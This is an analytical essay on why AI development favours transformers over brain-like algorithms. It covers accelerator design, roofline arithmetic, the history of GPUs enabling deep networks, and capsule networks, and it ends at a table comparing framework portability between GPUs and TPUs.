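# Hardware, Software and Capital Lock-In: Why AI Development Favors Scaled Transformers over Brain-Like Algorithms

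## What AI chips are built to do, and the hardware lottery argument

Most of today's leading AI systems are transformers, a type of neural network. Companies improve them mainly by training larger ones on more data with more computation, an approach called the scaling paradigm. This training runs on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are chips that do many simple arithmetic operations at once. Engineers design these chips primarily for dense matrix multiplication, which multiplies two tables of numbers using every entry, including zeros. Transformers consist largely of such multiplications.

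In the brain, by contrast, most cells are silent at any given moment, circuits run in loops, connections change in response to nearby events, and cells signal with brief pulses. Brain-like algorithms are learning methods that copy some of these traits. Most of them run slowly on accelerators, and few people use them at large scale. They may simply be worse, or the cause may be lock-in, where past choices make the existing method cheaper to continue than to replace, whatever the merits of the alternatives. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what accelerators do well and why.

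### How an accelerator multiplies matrices

A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, numbers that set the strength of each connection. To compute one layer, the chip multiplies a list of input numbers (a vector) by a table of weights (a matrix). For each output, it multiplies every input by a separate weight and adds the results. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so a single vector takes that many multiplications and about as many additions. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number a chip does per second.

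*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, describes how a TPU multiplies a matrix of weights by another matrix. The weights start in the accelerator's main memory, outside the arithmetic units. The TPU copies blocks of both matrices into a small, fast memory on the chip, feeds them into a grid of multipliers, and copies the results back. These stages overlap, so the grid works on one block while the next is loading.

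Engineers call the grid a systolic array. In *Cloud TPU*, Google engineers Chao and Saeta (2019) step through a three-by-three version in which each cell holds one weight. The first number of the first input vector enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by its weight. On the next clock tick, the number moves to the cell below and the product moves to the cell on the right, which adds a product of its own. Numbers from the second and third vectors follow. After seven ticks, the nine cells have done all 27 multiplications for the three vectors. The chip reads each number from main memory once and uses it in three multiplications. In Google's real arrays, each number is used 128 or 256 times.

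Reuse on this scale saves a great deal of energy, because one fetch from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, which Chao and Saeta put at orders of magnitude more than the steps on the chip. Few computations permit as much reuse as matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, so doubling n gives eight times the arithmetic for four times the data. Accelerator designers have built on this property. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, reports that accelerators combine efficient dense linear algebra with memory layouts that reduce data movement. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy lists more FLOPs per memory access among the reasons specialized chips won. Hennessy also warns that massive parallelism can hide memory latency, the wait for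 any one item, but not a limit on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units.

### The speed limit, with an example

Three Berkeley computer scientists put that limit into one line. In the model of Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, a program's speed has two ceilings, and the lower one applies:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, FLOPs per byte moved × memory bandwidth)

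A program that does a lot of arithmetic on each byte is "compute-bound", meaning that the chip's peak arithmetic speed limits it. One that does little arithmetic per byte is "memory-bound", and the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives. Engineers still use this formula, and OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, a profiler for programs on TPUs and GPUs, plots it.

Take the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. NVIDIA, its maker, lists a peak of 82.6 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 1,008 gigabytes per second, or about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and 10¹² bytes/s. Suppose that each weight takes up 2 bytes and that the card multiplies the matrix by a single vector. Each weight then takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs for 2 bytes, or 1 FLOP per byte:

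min(8.3 × 10¹³, 1 × 10¹²) = 10¹² FLOP/s, or about 1.2% of peak

For the layer with 16.8 million weights, the card spends about 34 microseconds fetching the weights and 0.4 microseconds on the arithmetic.

The remedy is to multiply the same matrix by many vectors at once, a batch. The card fetches each weight once and uses it for every vector. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* derives the general rule. For 2-byte numbers, a batch of B vectors and a matrix with D rows and F columns, the number of FLOPs per byte is BDF / (BD + DF + BF). As long as B is small next to D and F, that comes to roughly B. The RTX 4090 therefore needs about 83 FLOPs per byte to reach its peak, and a batch of about 83 vectors provides them. (The vectors take up some bandwidth too, about 4% extra in this example, so the true figure is slightly higher.)

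The 82.6 trillion figure is the rate of the card's general-purpose cores. The card also has Tensor Cores, which do only the multiply-and-add steps of matrix multiplication. NVIDIA lists their peak as 165.2 trillion FLOP/s with 2-byte inputs and 4-byte running sums. A single vector reaches only 0.6% of that peak, and reaching all of it takes a batch of about 164 vectors. The Tensor Cores don't change the single vector's speed, because that is limited by the memory, which is the same. Data-center chips need even larger batches. How To Scale Your Model gives about 240 vectors for Google's TPU v5e and 298 for NVIDIA's H100.

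One way around this is to fit the weights into the small on-chip memory, which on a TPU has about 22 times the bandwidth of main memory. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a batch of about 11 is then enough in theory and about 20 in practice. The RTX 4090's largest on-chip cache holds 72 megabytes, or some 38 million 2-byte weights, which is plenty for a small experimental network but tiny by the standards of large models.

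The hardware penalty of a method, a simple measure of how poorly it fits a chip, is the chip's peak speed divided by the speed the method reaches on that chip. For the single vector on the RTX 4090, the penalty is 83, or 164 against the Tensor Core peak, so any quoted penalty should be given with the peak used to calculate it. For large dense multiplications, the penalty is close to 1. How To Scale Your Model reports that an H100 usually achieves 80–85% of its claimed peak and a TPU up to about 95%. The penalty measures only speed, so a method with a penalty of 83 that needs a thousandth of the operations still finishes about 12 times sooner than one running at peak speed.

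### Why transformers fit

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Its layers repeat two kinds of block. The attention block computes a score for each pair of tokens, then mixes the tokens' vectors in proportions set by the scores. For all tokens at once, this is a series of matrix multiplications. The feed-forward block multiplies each token's vector by a large weight matrix, applies a simple function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

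All tokens go through the same weights, so each token counts as one vector in the batch. During training the model processes every position of a text at the same time, so one text of 4,096 tokens supplies almost 14 times the batch an H100 needs. Real training runs use far more tokens per chip. An example in How To Scale Your Model spreads 512 such texts over 128 GPUs, or about 16,000 tokens per GPU.

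Backpropagation, the training method, also suits AI chips. It runs the network forward, compares the prediction with the right answer, and passes error signals backward through the layers to work out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, using the same weights.

Even so, transformers don't match the chips perfectly. When a transformer writes text, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to read all the weights again for each token. For a model with 200 billion weights on 32 TPUs, How To Scale Your Model calculates that the reading alone takes about 10 milliseconds per token. Companies can easily get around this memory limit by serving many users' requests in one batch.

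Engineers have also applied the transformer design to other kinds of data. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, describes an image model that cuts a picture into 196 patches and treats them like words, and an audio model that does the same with patches of a sound's spectrum. Faster matrix multiplication therefore speeds up all of these systems. Seol objects that this reuse is convergence within AI engineering and doesn't prove that vision, hearing and language need the same internal structure. The objection is fair, though it doesn't establish the opposite either.

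### Where brain-like algorithms stop fitting

Four traits recur in brain-like algorithms, and each one breaks the fit at a different point.

- Sparsity means that most weights or activities are zero. The chip either multiplies the zeros anyway or fetches scattered entries together with their positions, which means more bytes for each useful FLOP. For a sparse matrix times a vector, Williams and colleagues list 0.17 to 0.25 FLOPs per byte.
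- A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a state from each step to the next. No step can begin before the previous one ends, so a long text supplies one vector at a time, and the batch has to come from separate texts.
- A local learning rule changes each connection using only information available near it. If connections change while the network handles an example, every example in the batch soon has its own weight matrix, and batching no longer helps.
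- Spikes are brief all-or-nothing signals spread out over time. A GPU has to simulate many time steps, in most of which a given unit sends nothing.

An exercise in *How To Scale Your Model* considers a batch in which each vector is multiplied by a different matrix. With 1-byte numbers, the computation performs about 2 FLOPs per byte however large the batch is, so adding data can't bring such a method near the chip's peak speed. The other three traits are less limiting, since a designer can often change the method to restore part of the regular structure.

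### Hooker's argument

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay written at Google, gave the wider argument its name. A hardware lottery occurs when a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The hardware penalty measures how well an idea suits the hardware, but it is much harder to establish whether a neglected rival was just as good.

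Hooker argues from history that a breakthrough needs several conditions at once, and that the lack of one is enough to stop it. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because it was difficult to make parts precise enough, and engineers rediscovered its main concepts about a century later. Hooker's main example is deep neural networks, whose breakthrough was delayed for decades by the lack of a suitable chip.

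A second claim is economic. For about half a century, general-purpose processors improved so fast that a specialized chip was a poor investment, and AI researchers learned to treat hardware as a given. When that improvement slowed, chip makers turned to specialized designs. By Hooker's figures, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Makers therefore optimized for models that already had commercial uses. They could count on demand for matrix multiplication, but not for an operation from a recent paper. As a result, standard methods get faster with each generation of chips while unusual ones do not, as happened with the single vector on the Tensor Cores. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but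 very badly on accelerators.

Hooker concedes the argument's main weakness, which is that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The essay's evidence supports the claim that unusual ideas cost more to try, but it does not show that a better idea has lost. Hooker writes only that the field may be in the middle of a hardware lottery today. The essay cites the brain, with its decentralized local updates and tiny energy use, as a reason to think that deep networks may not be the only way. That is a good reason to believe another route to intelligence exists, but it leaves open whether anyone has an algorithm that captures it. Hooker's view that returns to size were shrinking, based on small accuracy gains from larger image models, has held up poorly, because larger language models have kept gaining ability since.

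Others draw stronger conclusions from the same idea. Seol argues that the economics of GPUs made the transformer the easiest choice rather than the principled one. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of chip, raises the question of whether it is a coincidence that the most popular algorithms consist mainly of the operation GPUs do best. It probably is not, but the cause could run either way, since engineers also built Tensor Cores and TPUs because matrix multiplication was already useful.

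In *All in on MatMul?*, a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, two Google DeepMind researchers, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025), worry that AI has become a monoculture, but they also present the counterargument that matrix methods won fairly. On this view, which they trace to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, the algorithms that make the best use of more computation win in the end, and deep networks have done so. Concentrating on one kind of chip also lets each improvement build on the last. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, likewise grants that the hardware lottery can speed up progress on ideas that fit the hardware.

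Results strongly support Sutton's reply, but it does not settle the question. In practice, "more computation" has meant more matrix multiplication, so the comparison favored methods that rely on it. A fairer test would compare methods by the operations they need as well as the time they take, then estimate how much of the difference redesigning the hardware could remove.

### Four kinds of lock-in

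People discussing lock-in often conflate four things that have different remedies. According to SIGARCH's post, funding, talent, compilers and access all center on the established technology, and as a result, lack of support keeps people from using a different kind of hardware, while the lack of users discourages support for it.

The lock-in from chips is physical. A method that does 1 FLOP per byte it moves to or from memory can reach at most 1/83 of the RTX 4090's peak speed, however well it is programmed, and only changing the method or the chip can raise that limit.

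Software can make a method slow even on a chip that could run it fast. Researchers write models in a framework, a library such as PyTorch or JAX, which calls kernels, small programs that engineers have tuned to carry out one operation on one chip. An operation without a good kernel runs slowly until somebody writes one, which takes skilled work but costs far less than a new chip. When Hooker wrote "The Hardware Lottery", unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights regardless of their position, suited neither the available chips nor the available kernels, and researchers were already working on special kernels for it.

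Capital influences research through the hardware companies have already bought. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg call capital the "ultimate gatekeeper" because if a cloud company has a thousand idle accelerators, research that fits them is more likely to happen, while an idea that needs a new kind of chip may never be developed.

People's training and their sense of which problems are worth a career also create lock-in. Until the mid-1990s, the AI field expected its students to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logic but, as Hooker notes, cumbersome for writing neural networks. Such habits can delay an idea even when existing hardware doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

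Capital differs from the other three in that money spent on GPUs hinders an algorithm that needs a different chip but helps one that runs well on GPUs, because the machines are already there.

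## How graphics chips made deep networks practical

Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of units, are Hooker's main example of a delayed idea. Most AI researchers took them up only after 2012, though their main parts existed long before. By Hooker's account, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image to look for the same pattern everywhere. Reusing the weights keeps their number low.

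### Slow processors and short-lived machines

In the 1980s and 1990s, most researchers had only central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers. A CPU of that time executed instructions more or less one by one and fetched data from memory through a single channel, a limit called the von Neumann bottleneck. This design suits programs with many different steps and little data. Multiplying large matrices repeats a few steps on a lot of data, so the CPU spent much of its time waiting for memory.

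In 1991 Kohn, Bilmes and colleagues, who wrote software for neural-network computers, rated a SparcStation 2 workstation at 2 million FLOP/s. In 2010 a network set a record for reading handwritten digits after more than 10¹⁵ weight updates. Each update takes at least one multiplication and one addition, so the workstation would have needed more than 30 years to train the network.

Much faster machines already existed. Kohn and colleagues listed a desktop system built around the Ring Array Processor at 100 million FLOP/s and a networked version at 1 billion. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) describes training networks at 900 million connections per second on an experimental IBM supercomputer with 566 processors. On arithmetic alone, that machine could have trained the 2010 network in two to four weeks. But researchers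 in 1989 lacked a fast parallel machine that an ordinary laboratory could afford.

Hooker blames part of this gap on machines designed for the wrong kind of AI. In this account, the Connection Machine of 1985 and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project favored logic programming, which neural networks hardly use. Hooker mistakenly includes the Ring Array Processor, which Kohn's group built for neural networks. A bias toward logic explains only some of the failures, because others built neural-network hardware too. One such device was an analog chip in 1991, and SIGARCH's blog, Computer Architecture Today, describes an optical computer that sent its signals with arrays of light-emitting diodes.

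Cost explains more of these failures. Hooker notes that neural-network chips needed custom silicon, which made each new version very expensive, and had no consumer market to pay for it. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, described dedicated machine-learning hardware as typically "expensive, unreliable, without libraries, poorly documented, and obsolete within a few years". One of the three had seen several such projects fail. The hardware became obsolete quickly because CPUs were improving so fast. According to the Google engineer Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design*, CPU performance doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003. At that pace, a special chip ten times faster than a CPU lost its lead in five years, and its designers spent part of that time building it.

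### How LISP and Prolog favored symbolic AI

Software also favored symbolic AI over neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic, meaning that people wrote down facts and rules and a program reasoned from them. LISP works naturally on lists of symbols, and a Prolog program is a set of facts and rules that the language searches for an answer, so a researcher could turn an expert's "if this, then that" knowledge almost directly into code. Neural networks instead need fast loops over large tables of numbers, and most people who worked on them used lower-level languages such as C++. Hooker dates the first language well suited to neural networks to 1992, when Matlab gained tools for them, and a healthier set of libraries to the 2000s, with Lush and Torch.

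Hooker concludes that the long popularity of symbolic AI "cannot easily be seen as independent" of these tools. That is reasonable, though researchers also chose LISP and Prolog for the work they already wanted to do. The software obstacle was also easier to get around than the hardware one. Kohn's group wrote its own neural network library by 1991, and the researchers who later brought networks to graphics cards also wrote much of their own code. LISP and Prolog made neural networks more tedious to try, but a 2-million-FLOP/s workstation would have been too slow in any language.

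### From game graphics to digit recognition

Affordable parallel hardware came from video games. To draw a scene, a GPU runs the same short program for every pixel. No pixel depends on its neighbors, so the GPU can work on many at once. Steinkraus and colleagues gave the price of a high-end card as $200–500.

Early users of graphics chips had to express their calculations as drawing operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, stored a weight matrix and a batch of inputs as two images, then had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. The color of each pixel gave one entry of the matrix product. Their network, which looked for text in images, ran about 20 times faster than on a CPU, and nearly 90% of the remaining time was spent preparing data for the card. However, they used the card only to run a network they had already trained.

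Training sped up less at first. Steinkraus and colleagues trained a two-layer network up to 3.3 times faster on an NVIDIA card than with their basic CPU code, but Intel's tuned library made the same CPU 2.2 times faster, so the card was then only 1.5 times faster than the CPU. An ATI card ran 7 times faster, but its arithmetic was too imprecise, and the networks trained on it made about twice as many errors. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) reports a similar pattern for convolutional networks, with gains of 3.1 to 4.1 times from a GPU and 2.4 to 3.0 times from better CPU code alone.

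In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a language similar to C that let programmers write ordinary calculations for a GPU, and much larger speedups followed. Raina, Madhavan and Ng observed in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) that slow training had forced researchers to use smaller models or fewer examples. They cut the training of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day, and reported speeds up to 70 times those of a dual-core CPU. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported a speedup of about 100 times for convolutional networks. The 2005 and 2006 results are a reason to treat such figures with care, because comparing a GPU with untuned CPU code exaggerates the GPU's advantage.

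The best evidence that a lack of computing speed had held back deep networks came from a Swiss group that changed little besides the hardware. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain layered networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits that researchers had worked on for more than a decade. They used standard backpropagation, simple random starting weights and an activation function (the simple function that each unit applies to its summed input) from the 1990s. The only recent ingredient was a consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 280, which ran backpropagation 40 times faster than the computer's CPU. Their best network, with 12 million weights, misread 0.35% of the test digits, against 0.39% for the previous record, which had relied on a more complex method. Training it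 took 114.5 hours and would have taken about half a year on the CPU.

The group noted that nobody seemed to have tried this before. Researchers believed that deep networks trained poorly because error signals shrink as they pass backward through the layers, and CPUs were too slow to show whether longer training would solve the problem. This supports Hooker's argument better than the speedups do, because slow hardware had made a workable method hard to test, and researchers took the lack of good results as a sign that the method was poor.

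A year later Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained large convolutional networks in days instead of months. They also set records on two sets of object photographs, with an error rate of 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images.

### AlexNet and the cat experiment

These were small images, and the wider field paid attention only when a network won on large ones. In the annual contest for ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. Dean reports that the winners in 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features and had error rates above 25%.

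In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet. They trained it on 1.3 million images for five to six days, using two consumer graphics cards. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16%. Dean notes that no other team had entered a neural network. In 2013 the vast majority of teams did, and the winning error rate fell to 11.7%.

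Google was meanwhile training networks on CPUs, at far greater expense. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, presented at a conference in 2012, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct 10 million images from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. Some units came to respond to faces and others to cats, although the images had no labels.

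A year later, a Stanford group repeated the experiment on three machines (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*). They trained a slightly larger network, with 1.8 billion weights, in a couple of days. Its best cat-detecting unit classified 73.0% of test images correctly, compared with 64.7% for guessing. Each machine had two four-core CPUs and four GPUs, so the Stanford system used 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs, while Google's used 16,000 CPU cores. Hooker incorrectly describes the Stanford system as "two CPU cores and four GPUs". The news site The Register (2013) put the hardware cost at around $1 million for Google's system and $20,000 for Stanford's.

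The Stanford group had to alter the network to get this speed. Each unit in Google's design took input from its own small patch of the image, an idea that came partly from biology, and this made the weight matrix sparse. The group's first GPU code for such a matrix reached 300 billion FLOP/s on cards that could do more than 1 trillion. The group then arranged the units in blocks that all took input from the same patch, which turned one large sparse multiplication into many small dense ones. Speed rose to 885 billion FLOP/s, compared with 1,080 billion for an ordinary dense multiplication on the same card, so the hardware penalty fell from a factor of more than 3 to about 1.2.

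But more computing power did not guarantee a better result. When Coates and colleagues trained a network with 11 billion weights on the same images, its best units were worse at detecting faces and cats than the smaller network's best units.

### How much of the delay hardware explains

There are three rival explanations for the delay, and each is partly right.

Larger labeled datasets are also a strong explanation for the success of these old designs, but not a complete one. *Distributed Training Large-Scale Deep Architectures* (2017) attributes that success to scale in both data and computation. ImageNet dates only from 2009, and without it AlexNet would have had no comparable contest to win. But the teams that lost in 2012 had the same images, and the 2010 and 2011 contests produced no such breakthrough. The 2010 digit-recognition record was also set on an old dataset. Cireşan and colleagues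 did create new examples by stretching and rotating its images, but they needed computing power to do so.

Better initial weights and activation functions explain less of the progress than graphics chips do. The Swiss group set records without them, though they did help on larger problems. AlexNet used a simpler activation function, and in a test on CIFAR-10 Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a network with this function reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older kind. That gain is much smaller than the 40-fold gain from the graphics card. Nobody reran the 2012 contest with each improvement removed, so the exact contribution of each is unknown.

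The most serious rival explanation is general growth in computing. Dean attributes the long wait to the computers of the late 1980s, which could handle only "almost toy-sized" problems, and says that networks needed two more decades of faster chips. The doubling times Dean gives imply that CPUs became roughly 7,000 times faster between 1989 and 2010. Slow computers were a hardware limit but not a hardware lottery, because they held back every method that needed a lot of arithmetic.

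The GPU's advantage over a CPU of the same period reflects how poorly CPUs suited neural networks. Assuming a 40-fold advantage, the difference equals a little over five doublings, or 8 to 11 years of CPU progress at Dean's rates. If laboratories had been able to buy an equally well-suited chip all along, deep networks might have reached their 2012 performance in the early 2000s. The misfit would then account for between a third and a half of the 23 years between LeCun's network and AlexNet. This estimate is probably high, because tuned CPU code would have narrowed the gap and ImageNet did not exist in the early 2000s, though an earlier success might have led somebody to build a large dataset sooner.

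### A win on borrowed chips

The case supports Hooker's main point. Deep networks looked worse than they were for years because the common machines ran them badly, and most researchers reasonably moved on to other methods.

A good idea can succeed without a chip designed for it. The GTX 280 was not designed for neural networks, and a small university team could afford the cards that trained AlexNet. Specialized chips came later. Dean recalls an estimate at Google that running its new speech-recognition network on CPUs would require doubling the number of computers in the company's data centers. That estimate led Google to design the first TPU, which ran networks 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its day.

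But only methods that suited a graphics card could take this cheap route. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues looked for algorithms to run on GPUs and rejected support vector machines, decision trees and several other popular methods because they needed to read memory too often. Neural networks were suitable because they rely on matrix multiplications. The hardware lottery, which had counted against them on CPUs, now worked in their favor. A brain-like method that needs scattered memory reads would be rejected for the same reason as decision trees.

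## Software built around common operations: capsule networks and a portability test

The first groups to train large networks on graphics cards wrote much of their own GPU code, but most later researchers never had to. In 2014 NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of kernels for the operations that convolutional networks use most, to go with cuBLAS, its library for matrix arithmetic. By 2018 nearly all common frameworks relied on these libraries, as Nair and Jiang noted in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018). If the libraries covered every operation in a model, a researcher could describe it in a few lines of Python and get close to the speed of expert-written code. An operation they didn't cover ran as a chain of standard kernels, often with a lot of copying in between. Capsule networks, which Hooker uses as an example of an idea that accelerators run badly, needed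 several such operations.

### Capsules and routing by agreement

A unit in a convolutional network outputs one number, which measures how strongly a feature is present. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, replaced such units with capsules, which are groups of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that an object or part is in the image, and its direction encodes properties such as position, size and slant. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trace the idea to the visual cortex and to psychological evidence that people recognize objects by breaking them down into parts.

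The network has to work out which parts belong to which object. It does this separately for every image, in four steps:

1. Each lower capsule multiplies its vector u by a different weight matrix W for each capsule in the layer above. The product is a vote, a prediction of what the upper capsule's vector should be.
2. Each upper capsule adds up the votes it receives, giving each vote a weight c (the coupling coefficient). All of a lower capsule's coefficients are equal at first, and they always sum to 1.
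3. A "squash" function shortens the sum s to a length below 1 without changing its direction: v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) × (s / |s|).
4. The program multiplies each vote by v, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is large if the vote agrees with the upper capsule's output, and the program then raises the coefficient for that pair at the expense of the lower capsule's other pairs.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, for three passes in total in the best version. Suppose one lower capsule has detected a loop and another a vertical stroke. Each votes on where a 9 would be and where a 6 would be. If the loop is at the top of the stroke, only their votes for the 9 coincide, so both capsules end up sending most of their output to the 9.

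The first results were good. On MNIST, the handwritten digits that the Swiss group had used, the capsule network misread 0.25% of the test images, while an ordinary convolutional network with more than four times as many weights misread 0.39%. On pairs of overlapping digits, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2% and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. Sabour and colleagues also trained networks only on upright digits and tested them on rotated and stretched ones. The capsule network got 79% right, and a convolutional network of similar size got 66%. All of these images were small and simple, so the next step was to try larger ones.

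### Why capsules ran slowly

The MNIST network's last layer connects 1,152 lower capsules of 8 numbers each to 10 upper capsules of 16 numbers each. For each image, the layer takes in 9,216 numbers and computes votes totaling 184,320 numbers, 20 times as many. If a framework computes the votes with one kernel and adds them up with another, the first kernel writes all the votes to main memory and the second reads them back.

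The formula from *How To Scale Your Model* gives about 7 FLOPs per byte moved for computing the votes as a separate step, with 2-byte numbers and a batch of 100 images. An RTX 4090 needs 83 to reach its peak. A single kernel that computed the votes and added them up inside the chip would avoid writing them to memory and do about 60 FLOPs per byte. This is a rough estimate for one layer, but it suggests that most of the misfit came from splitting the work into standard operations rather than from the chip itself.

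Somebody therefore had to write that single kernel or use a program to generate it. Such programs already existed. Facebook's *Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), for example, turned a mathematical formula into a CUDA kernel and then searched automatically for faster versions.

Two Google researchers, Barham and Isard, tried kernel generators while working on capsule networks and described the difficulties in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). The measurements here come from Acolyer's summary of the paper. Capsule layers ran reasonably well on a CPU but ran into trouble on accelerators. To test the generators, Barham and Isard had one produce a kernel for an ordinary two-dimensional convolution. After an hour's search, the kernel was still 8 times slower than peak performance. Tensor Comprehensions did once beat a hand-tuned CUDA kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full model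 contains many kernels, and a researcher who changes the model has to repeat the search.

The fastest solution in both PyTorch and TensorFlow (Google's older framework) was to build the capsule layer out of operations the frameworks already had. Those operations require data in fixed arrangements, so the program copied and rearranged about 100 times more data than the calculation needed. This slowed the program considerably, because moving data is usually the bottleneck on such a chip.

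Barham and Isard saw a wider deadlock between frameworks and compilers behind this. Compilers get the best performance from accelerators by heavily optimizing a few large kernels, and frameworks then offer researchers only the operations those kernels provide. Their example is naming the dimensions of a table, so that a program can refer to "height" instead of "dimension 2". This would make programs easier to read and reuse, but named dimensions are hard to connect to kernels that require dimensions in a fixed order. Compiler engineers, in turn, have little reason to support named dimensions because no popular framework uses them.

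However, some of the slowness came from the researchers' own code. Nair and Jiang, then at Princeton, rewrote three pieces of the most popular PyTorch version of the capsule network in ordinary PyTorch, without adding new kernels. One change replaced eight small convolutions with a single large one. Training became 2.2 times faster on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card. An hour of training then covered the 60,000 MNIST images more than 60 times, so speed was not a barrier on this dataset.

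They also tried Tensor Comprehensions. Kernels that merged several steps ran 4 to 7 times faster than the standard chain when the network was only making predictions. None of the generated kernels helped with training, which also needs a kernel for the backward pass. One generated pair of forward and backward kernels ran 8 times slower than the standard ones, and for some operations the tool could not express the backward pass.

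### Why capsules also failed on their merits

Slow kernels only partly explain why capsule networks never scaled to large images. Routing was supposed to connect capsules into a new part-whole tree for each image. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 versions of the network on distorted digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, and found that routing mostly failed to do this. In a network with four routing layers, a typical capsule in the second or third layer sent its output to fewer than two of the 16 capsules above it, and these connections barely changed from image to image.

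Adding layers made things worse. Many capsules went silent during training and never recovered. The error signal that reaches a capsule's weights is proportional to the capsule's activity, and the signal that reaches the capsule is proportional to those weights, so when both are close to zero neither can grow. In the fourth layer 63% of capsules were dead, and in some other experiments up to 84% were. Networks without routing, in which every coefficient stayed equal, classified images more accurately than networks with routing.

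Routing also required many operations, a problem no kernel could fix. For n vectors of d numbers going into a layer and n coming out, routing takes time proportional to n²d², while the attention block in a transformer takes time proportional to n²d + nd². With 1,000 vectors of 16 numbers, that is 256 million steps for routing and about 16 million for attention. These counts ignore constant factors, but the difference in operations would exist on any chip. Attention closely resembles routing in that it also mixes vectors in proportions that depend on the input. Its proportions sum to 1 over the inputs instead of the outputs, and Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that attention therefore avoids the problem of dying capsules.

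The best capsule network named the exact category of 60.07% of ImageNet images, according to the same paper, while the best transformer and convolutional networks exceeded 90%. Mitterreiter and colleagues mainly tested the original routing method and acknowledge that they could not cover every variant, so a good way to implement the broader idea of part-whole trees may still be undiscovered.

Faster kernels could plausibly have let researchers find and repair these faults sooner, but researchers did publish many variants after 2017, including several new routing methods, and the faults appeared in networks small enough for anyone to train. Capsules are therefore good evidence that software makes unusual operations inefficient, but poor evidence that it held back a better method. Hooker's essay and the paper by Barham and Isard both appeared before Mitterreiter and colleagues published their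 tests.

### A test of 191 functions on two kinds of chip

Capsules are one case, and researchers who struggle with their tools are more likely to write about it than those who do not. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-authored, measured the problem more systematically. It tested how many of a framework's functions still work, and how fast they run, when a program moves from a GPU to a TPU.

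The researchers listed every function in three frameworks: 2,898 in PyTorch, 2,718 in TensorFlow and 1,091 in JAX, Google's newer framework. They counted how often each one appears in a large collection of public Python code. From each framework they took the 20 most used functions, plus five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. After exclusions, 63 functions remained for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX. For each function they adapted the framework's own tests and ran them on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and a v3-8 TPU. They counted a function as a complete failure if none of its tests ran and a partial failure if only some did. They ran each test three times and averaged the running times.

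| Framework | Failed wholly or partly on GPU | Failed wholly or partly on TPU | Slower on TPU, among functions that ran on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

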